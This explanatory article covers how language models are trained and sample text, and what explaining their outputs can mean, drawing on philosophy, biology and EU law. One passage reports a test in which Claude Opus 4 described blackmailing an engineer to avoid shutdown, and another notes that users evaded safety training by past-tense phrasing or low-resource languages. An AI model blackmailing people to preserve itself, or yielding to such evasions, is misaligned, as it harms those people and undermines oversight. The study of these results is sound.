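# Explaining AI outputs by how models are trained, and the limits of that explanation

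## How training and prompting lead to an output

An explanation by training says that an AI system writes as it does because its developer trained it on a great deal of text to predict words and earn rewards. Most of these systems are large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. How much an explanation by training achieves depends on the two separate processes that lead from a developer's code to a line of text. First, the developer trains the model, which takes weeks or months. The finished model then answers many requests, while the numbers inside it stay as training left them.

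### The training recipe

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Programmers write the operations but not the numbers they multiply by. These numbers, called weights or parameters, determine whether the model produces fluent prose or gibberish. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports that there are billions or even trillions of them, and that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. Researchers therefore start with random values and use a procedure to adjust them.

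The training recipe is everything that determines a training run. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, divide it into several parts. The architecture is the layout of the operations. The data are the examples, here mostly text. The objective is a single number that measures how well the network does on the data, and training works to lower or raise it. The learning rule specifies how to change the weights based on the objective. The recipe must also include the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to its complexity, though researchers dispute how well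 anyone understands the resulting network.

Text enters the network as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a typical vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). For any stretch of text, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

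Training compares these probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

The loss is zero when the network gave the next token in the training text a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. In an invented example, the training text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". After "is", the network gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, "Sydney" 0.25 and one other token 0.05. (A real model would spread some probability over its whole vocabulary.) The loss on "Canberra" is −ln 0.70, about 0.36. If the text had wrongly said "Sydney", the loss would have been −ln 0.25, about 1.39, and training would have pushed the network towards predicting "Sydney".

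The push itself is one line of mathematics, the gradient descent step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and L(θ) for the loss, averaged over a batch of examples. For each weight, the gradient ∇L(θ) contains the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

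In a simplified example, the three scores behind the Australian probabilities are themselves the weights. For this loss, the gradient for each score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. That gives −0.30 for Canberra, +0.25 for Sydney and +0.05 for the other. One step with η = 1 raises Canberra's score by 0.30 and lowers the rest, so the probabilities become roughly 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. The loss drops from 0.36 to 0.23.

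A real network computes its scores from billions of weights that it also uses for every other sentence, so a step that helps with Canberra slightly shifts the probabilities in unrelated contexts too. The steps are also far smaller, and training takes a great many of them. According to Quanta Magazine, the prediction task is repeated trillions of times. Laboratories use more elaborate learning rules than the one above. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its models of that name, attributes faster and more stable training to a rule called Muon.

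### Pretraining and post-training

Developers run this procedure in stages, changing the data and the objective between them. The first stage, pretraining, uses by far the most text, and its objective is the next-token loss just described. DeepSeek trained the larger of its V4 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports training a later model on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing documents but not yet dependable as an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its data.

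Post-training turns the base model into the assistant. It starts from the pretrained weights and usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts and good answers supplied by the developer. The loss is the same as before, except that it typically counts only the tokens of the answer, with the prompt serving as context, as *WildTrace* (2026) notes. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), this stage teaches the model to follow instructions, format responses, and handle the chat template, the fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model.

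The next stage, reinforcement learning, trains the model to increase a reward instead of reducing prediction error. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and the learning rule makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. No one needs to write an ideal answer beforehand.

*LoongSage* (2026) describes how developers first got the reward from a separate model fitted to people's comparisons of answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), and how some later replaced that model with a program that checks the result. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute, skips the scoring loop and trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

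Checkable rewards can change a model a great deal. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning with rules that checked only accuracy and format. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) that it also uses reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before the answer.

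Many 2026 training recipes add on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes text and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. DeepSeek used this to merge separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields into the single V4 model. In its V4.1-Flash report, DeepSeek calls fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation the standard paradigm, and says that all the substantive changes in that model's post-training were in the data. The order can vary. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes distillation before reinforcement learning, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that frontier recipes often repeat stages: DeepSeek-R1 went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on the best outputs of the model so far, and more reinforcement learning. Describing such a system as "trained on human text" is therefore incomplete,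 because part of its data came from models.

The most complete public recipe of this kind is for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate weights for every stage with their paper, *Olmo 3* (2025). They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then extended the model to long documents. They followed this with fine-tuning, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. Their main reasoning model, with 32 billion weights, took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, 47 for the base model and 9 for post-training. The total includes repeated runs to find good settings. Post-training took a smaller share for InstructGPT, a 2022 ancestor of ChatGPT. Türkoğlu reports that its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning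 together took about 65 units of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining.

Commercial laboratories publish much less. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, July 2026) covers the training in a few paragraphs. It lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models as training data, followed by post-training towards the values in a document that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) adds that the text runs to more than 10 trillion tokens and includes some users' chats, the contents of acquired physical texts, and preference data for reinforcement learning. The openness that Simon and colleagues describe is therefore limited to people who have the files, and an outsider who explains one of Claude's answers by its training has only an outline of that training to work from.

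### From the prompt to the text

Once the model is in service, its weights stay fixed, and the input varies from one request to the next. The user sees only part of this input. An application typically starts it with a system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions about tone, role and limits. The conversation so far follows, including the user's latest message, which is called the user prompt. The application may also search a database or the web and add what it finds. The model receives all of this as one long sequence of tokens, which is the prompt in the broad sense.

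Retrieved text alone can determine a model's answer. Türkoğlu describes a test by Lewis and colleagues in which a model answered questions about world leaders using an index of Wikipedia. With the 2016 index, it correctly answered 70% of questions about 2016's leaders but only 4% of those about 2018's. Swapping the index changed its answers without any retraining. Worked examples in the prompt also have an effect, though a smaller one. Adding some solved questions to the prompt raised the score of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, from 64.3% to 71.2% on a trivia test.

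The network then processes the sequence in what engineers call a forward pass. Each token becomes a list of numbers, and layer after layer updates these lists. An operation called attention lets each position draw on earlier ones, so that "river" a few words back can settle which sort of "bank" is meant. At the last position the network ends up with a list h that reflects everything before it. The score of each candidate token i is

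z(i) = w(i) · h + b(i)

where w(i) and b(i) are weights belonging to that token. They are the same for every request. The list h is different for every prompt, and that is why one token can score high in one place and low in another. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it did in training.

Up to this point the process is deterministic: with the same weights, tokens and numerical conditions, the forward pass gives the same probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal stress this because people often call the model itself random. Chance enters when a separate piece of software, the decoder, picks a token. A greedy decoder always takes the most probable one. More often the decoder samples, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. The decoder then adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the network runs again for the next one. A reasoning model produces its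 chain of thought in the same way, and that chain of thought becomes part of the input for the answer that follows.

One token sampled early can therefore change all the text after it. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ 20-token continuations, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

The whole chain fits into two functions:

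weights = Train(architecture, data, objective, learning rule, seed)

output = Sample(probabilities given weights and prompt, random draw)

In practice, Train runs several times, and each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced. Sample covers the whole loop of scoring possible next tokens, drawing one and appending it to the text, so "random draw" stands for a series of draws, one per token. These draws are separate from the seed used in training. They usually come from a pseudo-random generator, so someone who restores the generator's state and keeps everything else the same can reproduce an output exactly.

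It is hard for a commercial service to produce the same output every time it receives the same prompt. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change how the arithmetic is rounded. When two tokens are nearly tied, this tiny difference may be enough to change which one is chosen, even with a greedy decoder, which always picks the most probable token.

### Drawing Canberra or Sydney

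Suppose that, after "The capital of Australia is", a finished model gives Canberra a probability of 0.70, Sydney 0.25 and one other token 0.05, the same invented figures as before. The decoder draws a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.70 yields Canberra, one from 0.70 up to 0.95 yields Sydney, and anything higher yields the other token. Over many requests, the output is Sydney about one time in four, although Canberra is nearly three times as probable.

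Developers can adjust these odds without changing the weights. The most common control is the temperature, T. The decoder divides every score by T before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025 before rescaling. These add up to 0.555, so Sydney's share is 0.0625 / 0.555, or about 11%.

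| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Another common control, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026) explains. In this example, a threshold of 0.9 excludes the third token, and Sydney's chance rises slightly to 26%. If the threshold is 0.7, Sydney never appears because Canberra's probability is enough to reach the threshold.

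If the draw is 0.81, the user reads "Sydney" at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same draw gives "Canberra", because Canberra's share of the interval extends to 0.88. Pasting an encyclopedia entry on Canberra into the prompt might have had the same effect by changing the probabilities the model assigns.

Three things each partly explain why the model wrongly answered "Sydney." Training produced weights that give Sydney a 25% probability after this prompt. The prompt did not include an encyclopedia entry. The random number drawn during sampling was 0.81, and any number below 0.70 would have produced "Canberra."

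## What is being asked when someone asks why an AI said something

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when Agnes Tolworth, an obscure Victorian painter made up for this example, was born. The chatbot answers "14 March 1871", but her parish register gives 2 November 1868. The user then asks why the chatbot said that. The user may want to know why it gave this particular date, why it makes up dates for obscure people, or how a program that predicts text can supply anyone's birth date. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

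### An output, a tendency or a capability

An output is one text produced on one occasion, here the date 14 March 1871. A tendency is a pattern across many outputs, such as giving confident but wrong dates for obscure people. A capability is something the model can do in suitable conditions, such as giving the right birth date for Charles Darwin.

Suppose that when asked the question about Tolworth, the model has a 10% probability of admitting that it does not know, and the other 90% is spread evenly over 300 dates. (The probability of a whole date is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.) Each date has a probability of 0.3%. If 1,000 users asked the question, about 900 would get a date and about three would get 14 March 1871. Someone who knows why the model usually offers a date, perhaps from the statistics of rarely mentioned facts, can explain why about 900 users get one, but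 has no reason to expect 14 March 1871 over the other 299 dates.

Explanations of single outputs have the opposite weakness. The random draw that selected 14 March 1871 helps explain this answer, but it doesn't help explain the model's answer about the next painter.

Establishing what a model can do is harder than it looks. A model that gives a wrong date might give the right one if the question were worded differently, and a single right date could be luck. Even the results of a large test need interpreting. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* calls it a deep question whether language models possess capacities such as grammar, because the answer depends on whether the tests measure those capacities.

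Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable, make similar distinctions. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2026) call an explanation of a specific decision "justification" and a more general explanation "teaching". They also distinguish explanations of how a model used its input from those that include how training data produced the model. Their example is an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know how the system used the image, and also how training led to the mistake, because that may suggest where else the system will fail. Sheh and Monteath find that researchers have largely forgotten explanations by training. Popular accounts of chatbots, however, tend to start with such explanations.

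### Why this date rather than another

A why-question often has an unspoken alternative. A contrastive explanation makes the alternative explicit and looks for whatever made the difference between it and what happened. The user's question about Tolworth changes with the alternative she has in mind:

| Contrast | What might make the difference |
|---|---|
| A date rather than "I don't know" | Training that favored answering, or an instruction in the system prompt |
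| 1871 rather than 1971 | The word "Victorian" in the question |
| 14 March 1871 rather than 2 November 1868 | Whether the training data contained the true date, and whether the weights retained it |
| 14 March 1871 rather than 15 March 1871 | Perhaps only the random draw |

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, formalizes questions about what would have happened otherwise. The answer, written Y_{X = x′}(u), is the output Y that would have occurred if the input X had been x′, under the same background conditions u. To find it, an investigator works out the background conditions from what actually happened, changes one part of the input, and computes the new output. For Tolworth, an engineer would restore the random draw, delete "Victorian" from the question and run the model again. If the answer became 14 March 1971, the word had caused the model to give a date in a different century.

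Such tests can be easy to run but hard to learn from. When 300 dates have nearly equal probabilities, adding a comma to the question might shift them enough for the same random draw to select a different date. It would then be true that the model gave its original answer because the comma was missing, but few people would accept that as the reason.

Karimi goes further and argues that a true causal model of the relevant system is both necessary and sufficient for answering the main questions in explainable AI. Karimi concedes that people cannot follow billions of small steps inside a network, and calls for methods that group these steps into larger, understandable causes. The questions Karimi lists concern the data, the workings of a model and its individual decisions, but not how training produced the model.

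### Causes in the moment and causes in the past

Biologists distinguish an animal's history from its present circumstances when they explain its behavior. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Ernst Mayr (1961) gave the example of a warbler that began its autumn migration from his summer home in New Hampshire. Proximate causes are the immediate ones, such as the bird's physiology and the shortening days. Ultimate causes are evolutionary. Natural selection left warblers with a genetic program that makes them leave when the days shorten. Mayr argued that proximate and ultimate explanations answer different questions and are not alternatives.

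The proximate causes of the model's answer about Tolworth's birth date are the prompt, the computation through the fixed weights and the random draw. The ultimate cause is the training that set those weights. Telling the user that the model learned to predict text therefore doesn't contradict telling her that the random draw produced 14 March 1871. Some researchers, including Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, still give priority to the explanation from training.

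Mayr would probably have resisted this use of his distinction. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, he said that inanimate matter has only one set of causes, while living organisms always have both. Training gives a model a history that shaped its behavior, but the process differs from evolution. Natural selection works on a population, in which inherited variants spread if they help their bearers reproduce, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network. A biologist can also often say how migration helped the warbler's ancestors, but training may have favored giving some date without ever favoring the particular date the model gave.

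Biologists still argue over the distinction. Fifty years later, Laland, Sterelny and colleagues concluded in *Cause and effect in biology revisited* that its influence had been both good and bad, and they discussed it alongside current debates such as that over niche construction. In niche construction, organisms change the surroundings that then select among them, as beavers do with dams, so their behavior becomes part of their evolutionary history. Reinforcement learning has a similar loop, because the model writes the answers that then receive rewards. If the model happened to state a date confidently during training and received a high reward, that answer became one of the ultimate causes of its later answers.

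The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, fits machines more easily. *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (Dretske, 2004) defines a triggering cause as an event or condition that an effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause as an event that makes the trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example of a computer, moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Similarly, the user's question triggered the answer about Tolworth, and training caused the model to respond to such questions with a date.

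The word "regularly" is a problem here because only about three in 1,000 users who asked this question would get 14 March 1871. One solution is to count the random draw as part of the trigger. Another is to treat the set of probabilities as the effect, since the same prompt regularly produces the same probabilities. But then the trigger explains why this date had a probability of 0.3%, not why it appeared.

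The system prompt is also hard to classify as either a structuring or a triggering cause. It resembles a structuring cause because a developer may write "always give a direct answer" once, before any user arrives, and so change how the model responds to every later question. But the instruction enters the network in the same sequence of tokens as the question that triggers the answer.

The cursor also differs in that programmers wrote its link to the mouse and can point to the code, whereas no one wrote a link between Tolworth and 14 March 1871. A developer can correctly name training as the structuring cause without knowing which training examples mattered or how they changed the weights.

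### What someone could know about the answer

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) classifies what people can know about a program, rather than classifying causes as Mayr and Dretske do. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. A person can have any one of these without the others. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's electronics and corrupt its data, and someone who studied only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding the error.

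For the birth date, functional transparency would mean knowing the rule the model follows for such questions. One guess is that it outputs a stored date if it has one and otherwise produces a date typical of the period. Structural transparency would mean knowing how the parts of the network carry out the rule. Run transparency would require the full prompt, the probabilities, the random draw and details of the hardware, all of which a company could record.

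Creel's scheme becomes ambiguous when a program learns, as she acknowledges in a footnote. A machine learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. She invites others to subdivide her categories where that helps. For a language model, each kind of transparency can apply either to training or to the trained model:

| Kind of transparency | Training | The trained model's answer about Tolworth |
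|---|---|---|
| Functional | The developer knows the objective and the learning rule | The rule for obscure birth dates is largely unknown |
| Structural | The developer can read the training code | The arithmetic is known, but the role of each part is largely unknown |
| Run | The developer can record the data order, seed and hardware | The operator can record the prompt, probabilities and draw |

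Full records do not fill the gaps in the right-hand column. Creel points out that, at least in a smaller neural network, someone with the weights and an input image could trace every neuron's response and predict the network's classification, but might still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Creel also warns that tracing one path from an input to an output does not make the whole model transparent.

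Her analysis sets aside secrecy and covers only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users of these systems. Outsiders have a further problem, because the developer may not share the records. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif notes that "opacity" is used both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of people trying to understand them. The public argument over whether AI is a "black box" involves both senses.

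### Grown or built?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei argues that modern AI differs fundamentally from ordinary software. A character in a video game says a line because a programmer put it there, he writes, but when a generative model summarizes a financial document, its makers do not know at any precise level why it chooses certain words over others. He quotes his co-founder Chris Olah, who likes to say that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these, much as a gardener can choose a plant's species, water, sunlight and trellis but cannot predict its exact shape.

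Amodei thinks this ignorance is temporary. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) will be a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. He worries that powerful AI may arrive before then.

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers understand the process that adjusts a model's numbers but not the mind that results, so they cannot be confident that a superhuman system would want what they intended. Trott has seen the "grown, not made" metaphor in discussion of the book.

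Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a June 2025 column, brought the claim to a wider audience, stating that even experts cannot explain exactly why a model gives a particular answer. In support, it quoted a line attributed to OpenAI's researchers about lacking explanations for particular outputs. The line came from a ChatGPT answer, though Axios says a person at OpenAI confirmed it was accurate. By its end, the column had moved from particular outputs to tendencies, making the much stronger claim that no one knows why models make things up and threaten users. A developer who cannot explain why a model gave the date 14 March 1871 may still know a good deal about why models invent dates.

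In *The Black Box Myth*, an article for Tech Policy Press, the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2025) criticizes this kind of coverage. He discusses a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 fictional emails showing that an engineer planned to shut the system down and implying that the engineer was having an affair. In 84% of its responses, the model described blackmailing the engineer. Axios reported that Anthropic was unsure why. Salvaggio finds the result unsurprising, because the prompt set up a drama with only two outcomes, blackmail or accepting shutdown, and the model produced text to match. He accepts that no one can see how a model infers specific correlations from its training data, but argues that people mistake this gap in our understanding of the statistics for hidden moral reasoning.

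Salvaggio's main complaint is that talk of a black box distracts from what companies could disclose. They could publish their system prompts, their training data, the criteria they use to assess that data, and the ways they modify a user's text or the model's reply, all of which reflect people's decisions. He cites Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk promoted as a seeker of truth. According to Salvaggio, its distinctive brand came from an instruction in the system prompt to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Someone who wonders why Grok sounds contrarian would learn more from reading that instruction than from studying a map of its neurons.

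Salvaggio's explanation of the blackmail test is less complete than he suggests. A prompt that allows two outcomes cannot by itself explain why the model chose one of them 84% of the time, rather than 50% or 10%. He attributes the choice to correlations in language, which is plausible but would have to be tested, for example by varying the emails while keeping both outcomes available. He also says that what appears most often in the data appears most often in the model's text. This is little help with Tolworth, whom the data may mention once or not at all. Post-training can also change which responses are common.

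According to Trott, developers know how they trained a model, and outsiders can inspect any weights they publish. But researchers do not thoroughly understand which abilities will develop as by-products of learning to predict text, or why. They also do not know exactly how the weights produce a model's behavior, although Trott thinks they are making progress.

He compares this to a machine of cogs and levers that engineers train to emit particular patterns of exhaust. To their surprise, it also learns to drive. The engineers know how they trained it and can examine every cog, but they do not know exactly which cogs make it move forwards or backwards. Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor of growth. It conveys that people can create something without fully understanding it, but not what they fail to understand.

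Amodei and Salvaggio agree on much of this. Amodei lists the choices that developers make, and Salvaggio accepts Amodei's description of the connected neurons as opaque. Amodei mostly wants to know about mechanisms, while Salvaggio wants to know what people decided and who is accountable. If a biographer complained about Tolworth's birth date, the disclosures Salvaggio wants might show that the system prompt discouraged the chatbot from admitting ignorance. The research Amodei wants might show how the network produced 1871.

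They still disagree about how much the unexplained mechanisms matter. Amodei thinks they make it hard to predict or rule out dangerous behavior such as deception. Salvaggio thinks that dwelling on them helps companies sell their products and draws attention away from the people AI already affects. On disclosure, Amodei supports requiring companies to reveal their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability, while Salvaggio emphasizes data and design. Neither has settled the factual question of how far a prompt and the patterns in the training data can explain something like the blackmail result.

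### The explanation that EU law requires

Courts have had to decide what a person can demand when an automated decision goes against her. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the proceedings, because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally and gave her a score that suggested very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as not creditworthy.

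An Austrian court had to determine what else the company had to disclose to CK. It appointed an expert, who recommended disclosing the personal data, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The court then referred the case to the EU's highest court.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The company had to give it in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, however complex the calculation. Neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that people cannot fully use their GDPR right to contest certain automated decisions unless they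 understand the reasons for those decisions. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a contrastive explanation. If she learned that she would have passed with a different address, she would know what to challenge without seeing the formula.

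A company that believes an explanation would reveal its trade secrets must still give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, so an AI giving the wrong date for a dead painter would not normally be covered. A lender that let a language model reject applicants on its own would probably have to comply with it. By the Court's reasoning, describing how the model was trained would not be enough, because the description would be the same for every applicant and would not show how the lender used the rejected applicant's data.

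Such a lender could rerun the model with a different income or address and report what changed, without knowing how the network reached either result. Sheh and Monteath call an explanation based on outside observation a post-hoc rationalization, and warn that it may have limited relevance to the underlying decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide whether testing a neural network from the outside would reveal the procedure "actually applied".

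## The case for explaining models by how they were trained

Some researchers hold that people can understand how a neural network is trained better than anything else about it, and that the trained weights may be beyond anyone's understanding. But a description of how a lender trained its model would not tell a rejected applicant why she was rejected. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that under 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network contains millions of weights. Their main subject is the brain, and they want neuroscientists to ask how it learns to work instead of how it works. They base the argument on artificial networks because researchers can inspect everything in them.

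### An argument from compactness

The argument has four premises:

1. To understand a system in a meaningful way, a person needs a compact description of it.
2. The training recipe has a compact description, since the architecture, objective and learning rule fit into a few pages of code.
3. The trained network has no such description, because its weights store knowledge of a complicated world.
4. Knowing the recipe tells people what to change to get a different model, and knowing the weights mostly does not.

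Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, at least for now, people understand neural networks best through the way they learn.

They support the third premise by comparing two games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. No one knows a short list of rules for playing Go that well. Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, so a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. Each new rule improves play a little, and there are always more to add. A network that plays Go well has to reflect this complexity.

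Everyday knowledge also includes facts that can't be derived from a principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. A network must store these facts to use them. Engineers have tried to shrink networks that classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, but could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters. According to Lillicrap and Kording, people could not make sense of the smaller networks either.

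They allow that a future "intermediate language" might describe trained networks compactly. But their test is demanding. A useful language of this kind would let a programmer write a powerful Go player directly, without training one.

### What the short description leaves out

The data are part of the training recipe, and no one can fit them into 100 lines. Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that someone could hear the contents and label of every training image read out and still not meaningfully understand the whole. For a language model, the full recipe is a far longer description than the weights. DeepSeek, for example, trained its larger V4 model on about 20 tokens for every weight.

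The argument also has a logical problem. The full recipe, including the data and the random seed, determines the weights (apart from small differences in how hardware rounds numbers), so a compact recipe would itself be a compact description of the weights, and the contrast between the two would disappear. The argument therefore works only if "recipe" means the code without the data. But that code can produce a huge range of models. The same code produces a model that writes English when run on an English encyclopedia and one that predicts Go moves when run on records of Go games.

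The third premise is about the whole network, but part of a network may be simple even if the whole is not. Lillicrap and Kording accept that people can model the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves, but they doubt that anything similar will work for complex abilities. Physicists can summarize countless gas atoms by temperature and pressure because the atoms are interchangeable and have short memories, whereas a brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth.

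They also expect a summary of the brain to perform the brain's tasks, which is more than most questions about outputs require. Suppose someone asks why a chatbot gave 14 March 1871 as the birth date of Agnes Tolworth, the invented painter. The answer needs to describe only the part of the computation that produced the date, not do everything the chatbot can do. Researchers can only find out whether such parts exist by looking for them.

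Someone could also rebuild a model without knowing how it chooses its outputs. Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how a trained network picks one Go move over another, even with access to every weight. Retraining the network would not help, because repeating the recipe exactly would produce a copy that makes the same move. The argument gives a good reason to think that training is easier to understand than the trained network, but an explanation of training doesn't answer a question about the network itself.

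The premise about knowing what to change is stronger. Lillicrap and Kording imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone who doesn't know how it learned. She could use it for its original task and little else, whereas someone with the training recipe could add categories, change the objective or build a larger version. This knowledge is still about how to make another model. A developer who wants fewer invented birth dates can see from the recipe which parts to adjust, but usually has to train a model to find out whether a change works.

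### Asking why a behavior developed

Seven years later, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, made a more ambitious case for studying training. In this position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, they criticize developers for acting like film-makers who leave mistakes for the editors to correct. One example is DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which mostly drew white men when a user asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model as biased as before.

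Biderman and colleagues accept that asking why a model did X on input Y can be useful, for example to satisfy customers or regulators, but they call the question "fundamentally limited" as science. They would rather ask why the model developed the behavior, because an account of the training process can apply to any model the process produces, rather than to one set of weights.

This is a reasonable priority for a science, but the narrower question is still worth answering. A general theory of how credit models develop would not have told CK, the Austrian phone customer, which of her data counted against her. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across several random seeds implicitly treat whatever is specific to one seed as noise. Yet those seed-specific details may explain the single output that someone is asking about.

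Biderman and colleagues measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the last. Prediction means forecasting a property of a model from its training setup, ideally before training begins. Intervention means noticing during training that something undesirable is developing and redirecting the training. Design means choosing the properties first, then constructing a training procedure that reliably produces them. They regard these abilities as necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past results without knowing what causes it.

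By this measure, the science still falls far short. Research on memorization is one of the better examples. The Pythia paper, which introduced a set of open models with copies saved throughout training, predicted that a model would be more likely to memorize text it saw late in training. The first experiments found that order made no difference, but later work with better methods confirmed the prediction. Yet even when the dataset and its order are known, no one can reliably predict which passages a large model will memorize without training that model.

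Designing training to produce a chosen behavior is harder still. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate found in US labor statistics. Matching those rates in the training data is not enough, and Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method produces the desired result.

Companies are already releasing these systems, so people who work on safety may feel they must reduce harm with whatever post-training fixes they have instead of waiting for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that such fixes are often necessary, but blame many recurring failures on relying on them. They cite evidence that users have got around safety training by putting a forbidden request in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

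### Predicting the loss

Simon and colleagues think a mathematical theory of training is already emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics". The name draws on an analogy with physics, in which gradients move a network through the space of possible weights as forces move objects through space. They do not expect the theory to describe everything, since a fully detailed description would be as complex as what it describes.

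Their most familiar evidence is the scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results.

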